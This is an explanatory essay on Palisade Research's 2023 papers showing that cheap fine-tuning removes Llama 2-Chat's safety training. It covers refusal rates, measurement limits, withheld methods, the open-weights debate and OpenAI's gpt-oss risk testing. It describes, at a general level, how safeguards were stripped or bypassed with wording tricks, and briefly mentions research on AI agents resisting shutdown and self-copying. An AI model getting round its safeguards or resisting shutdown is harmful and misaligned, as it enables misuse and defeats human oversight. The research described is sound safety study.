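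He treats burnout as an obstacle to doing good rather than a worthwhile sacrifice, and told Lempel that it had limited his own impact. His career guide's advice on supportive supervisors and funding for therapy is consistent with this view. The guide also assumes that most of a person's impact comes later in their career. If so, working to exhaustion in one's twenties is a poor strategy even for someone who cares only about impact.

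## What did his papers with Palisade Research show about open models?

Rogers-Smith's two AI papers, both from October 2023, tested whether safety training is still useful once people can download a model's weights. Both studied Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. He and his co-authors spent under $200 on each paper, very little compared with the effort Meta had put into that training.

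### Palisade Research and the two teams

Palisade studies how well AI systems can hack computers and how well they can deceive and manipulate people, and it reports its findings to policymakers and the public. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, explained the background to the papers to Daniel Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an April 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP. In summer 2023 he mentored Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade at MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior ones. Lermen and Gade started trying to reverse the safety training of a model that a Stanford team had built on Meta's first Llama. A few weeks later Meta released Llama 2, whose safeguards Ladish thought were "pretty decent", and they switched to that.

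Lermen led the paper on the largest Llama 2-Chat model, known as 70B because it has 70 billion weights. The first version lists all three authors under Palisade, while the final version lists Lermen as unaffiliated. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) covers the smaller 13B model. It lists Gade under Conjecture, an AI company, and IIIT Lucknow, a technical university in India, and the other three authors, including Rogers-Smith and Ladish, under Palisade. Neither paper states what Rogers-Smith did. The programme of a 2024 workshop where Lermen and colleagues had a talk names only Lermen and Rogers-Smith, and it doesn't describe their roles.

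Ladish told Filan that most people would have guessed that someone could cheaply reverse safety training, but he thought nobody had tested it. He wanted to know for certain and to "make this point clearly in public". He also thought the result mattered for alignment. If a little extra training can undo a model's good behaviour, anyone who stole the weights of a well-behaved system could remove its safeguards, and he didn't expect such safety training to be enough to align AGI.

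### The results

The original 70B model refused 744 of 783 harmful test requests, or 95%, and after the change it refused 5, or 0.6%. Its scores on two general tests, of academic knowledge and common sense, each rose by a percentage point, so Lermen and colleagues found no sign that it had become less capable. The altered 13B model followed about 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% of requests for hate speech. It did slightly worse than the original on most of eight general tests.

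Gade and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's original 13B model cost about $553,000, more than 2,700 times what the researchers spent removing its safeguards. Meta also hired over 350 people for just one stage of the safety training.

Ladish explained this imbalance by saying that a model learns about harmful subjects from the internet text it is first trained on, and that safety training teaches it when to withhold that knowledge but doesn't erase it. Filan objected that if refusing is such a shallow habit, it should be cheap to teach as well. Ladish suggested that the habit is shallow but has to cover a very wide range of situations, which would explain why a model may refuse a request in one language and answer it in another. He admitted that he didn't understand the mechanism, and the papers did not test his explanation.

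### What the refusal counts measure

Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". For the altered 70B model, a person also read every answer and added any refusals the search missed. They do not report the same check for the original model, so its count is less certain. The first version of the paper reports that the original model refused 618 of the same 783 requests, or 79%. The final version gives 95% without explaining the difference. This doesn't threaten the main result, because missed refusals would make the original model's refusal rate, and therefore the drop, look smaller than it was.

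The counting for the 13B model was more careful. Three contractors judged each answer without knowing which model had produced it, and Gade and colleagues settled the 3% of cases where the contractors disagreed.

Both teams built their requests by writing examples and having an AI model produce about ten variations on each. The 783 requests therefore contain only about 80 separate ideas, which is too few for fine comparisons between types of harm but plenty to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 0.6%. The altered 70B model was more likely to refuse requests about copyright, a category that Lermen and colleagues added later, and including those requests raises its refusal rate to 1.9%.

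The original model's safeguards were also easier to bypass than the 95% figure suggests. When Lermen and colleagues added a simple wording trick to another set of 520 harmful requests, the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models refused only 35% to 55% of them. Someone who had downloaded the original could therefore get many harmful answers without training anything, though removing the safeguards made it much more reliable to get them.

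A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much harm a model would do, because a model that answers everything may still give wrong or useless answers. Gade and colleagues partly addressed this by having a person rate each answer for helpfulness. The altered 13B model scored between "moderately" and "very" helpful. But only one person gave the ratings, on a three-point scale, and the paper does not mention any expert checking whether the instructions would work. Ladish said the altered models would answer any question but were "just not that smart".

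Filan raised the common criticism that such research rarely compares the model with a web search. Ladish agreed that this was the right comparison. He said there is basically no difference if Llama provides information in two seconds that someone could find on Google in five. Neither paper makes this comparison, so their evidence that the safeguards were removed doesn't establish how much this increased anyone's ability to cause harm.

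Other researchers confirmed the basic finding. Filan had seen at least three papers with much the same result in October 2023. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published a policy brief on one of them (Stanford HAI, 2024). In that paper, cheap fine-tuning made both Llama-2-Chat and ChatGPT-3.5 answer most harmful requests, and even fine-tuning on harmless material could weaken the safeguards. OpenAI keeps the weights of ChatGPT-3.5 secret but lets customers fine-tune it through a paid service, so the weakness isn't confined to open models. However, OpenAI can inspect what customers are doing and cut them off, which Meta can't do to someone running Llama on their own computer.

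What Lermen's paper added was mainly size, since the similar work it cites on open models had used smaller ones.

### What the authors withheld

The authors did not release the altered models, the dataset or their exact methods, though they offered to share the test requests. In the first version of the 70B paper, Lermen and colleagues wrote that they worried someone might misuse their model or copy their work. They thought the risk of misuse was low because other people had already published versions of Llama 2 that would help with almost anything. Gade and colleagues tested one of these, and it followed 60% to 80% of the harmful requests. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that their paper might still inspire imitators.

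Secrecy made the results harder to check because nobody outside the team could repeat the experiment exactly. Similar findings from other groups largely make up for this, but they also made the secrecy less useful. By April 2024 Ladish was relaxed about discussing the method because so many people had published their own. That July, *Badllama 3* (2024), Palisade's follow-up on Meta's next generation of models, reported that removing the safeguards cost a few dollars at most.

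### The argument over releasing weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests and can also screen requests and answers. Once the weights are public, only the training still protects it, and the two papers show that this offers little protection against someone willing to spend $200. Nobody can recall the copies if a model later proves dangerous after fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers find out what fine-tuning could do to a model before they release it.

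This is a fairly modest demand, because a developer could do the tests, find little danger and release the weights. Lermen and colleagues accept that open weights make some research possible, such as the lie-detection paper that some of Rogers-Smith's COVID-19 co-authors helped write. In the first version, they also mention that open weights let developers build on models they could never afford to train. They add that some of those developers won't use the safety measures researchers develop.

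The case against releasing Llama 2 was weaker than the refusal figures might suggest. In October 2023 Gade and colleagues thought that Llama 2 could probably already cause harm at scale, though they didn't know how much. The final version of the 70B paper cites 2024 studies by OpenAI and the research institute RAND on AI and biological attacks, and describes the scope of misuse risks from models of the time as "limited". Its argument therefore depends on a forecast that later models will be much more dangerous. If the forecast is right, it makes sense to start testing before those models arrive.

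Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, a newsletter article about other papers from October 2023, accepts that safety training is easy to undo but argues that companies should release weights anyway. (RLHF is a common method of safety training.) On this view, safeguards mainly protect a company from liability for its own products, and responsibility passes to whoever alters the model and uses it. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does little for victims if nobody can find the attacker. The article also says that developers won't have enough reason to build strong defences until particular capabilities are known to be a real risk. By then, a dangerous model's weights may already be public.

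Ladish expected AI to be used for hacking sooner than for biological attacks. He told Filan that few people want to commit bioterrorism, but ransomware is already a big industry, and a hacker needs knowledge more than equipment. He also thought debates about misuse tended to leave out the most important question, which was whether releasing ever more powerful weights would speed up the arrival of AGI or help someone build it carelessly.

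### Open models since 2023

Llama 2 is now an old model, and the papers matter mostly as an early demonstration. Developers now accept that safety training can be removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) started from that premise in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, when they tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. They criticise developers who report only how often a model refuses, because refusal rates describe the model as released and not what an attacker could turn it into. Rogers-Smith and his co-authors had called for the kind of test that Wallace and colleagues ran, but there is no evidence that their papers prompted it.

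Besides removing refusals, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker might have a computing budget of over a million dollars. They compared it with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, although it scored one point higher on one biology test. On a set of outside biology tests, it matched o3 and beat a leading open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by about 3 to 5 points. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the risk from existing open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

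They probably overestimated the added risk, because they didn't give the competing open models the same extra training. The standard itself is more questionable. If every developer only has to show that its model is not much more dangerous than the last one, the total danger can grow a great deal without any single release looking reckless. Tests by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI give some reason to expect such growth. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that, among Llama 3 models without safeguards, the larger ones had more dangerous capabilities. It cites Lermen's paper as part of the evidence that safeguards are brittle.

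One possible remedy is to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. Lermen and colleagues thought this might help somewhat, but not with knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such cut. That result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer removed nearly all of the material, because a model may learn a subject well from half of it.

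Researchers are still working on these problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) both cite OpenAI's study.

Attackers have begun using AI much as Ladish expected. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because hacking software was widely available and attackers could combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to models, so attackers could still have used AI even if developers had kept all weights secret. The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them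 no new capability. It is unclear how many of the attacks depended on a model whose safety training had been removed.

Palisade has moved on to other questions, such as whether AI agents resist being shut down. For 2026 it planned to study whether AI systems can copy themselves between computers, partly because people might deliberately set open-weight models loose to spread. It was also using open-weight models in its research because they let staff examine a model's reasoning and internal workings directly.
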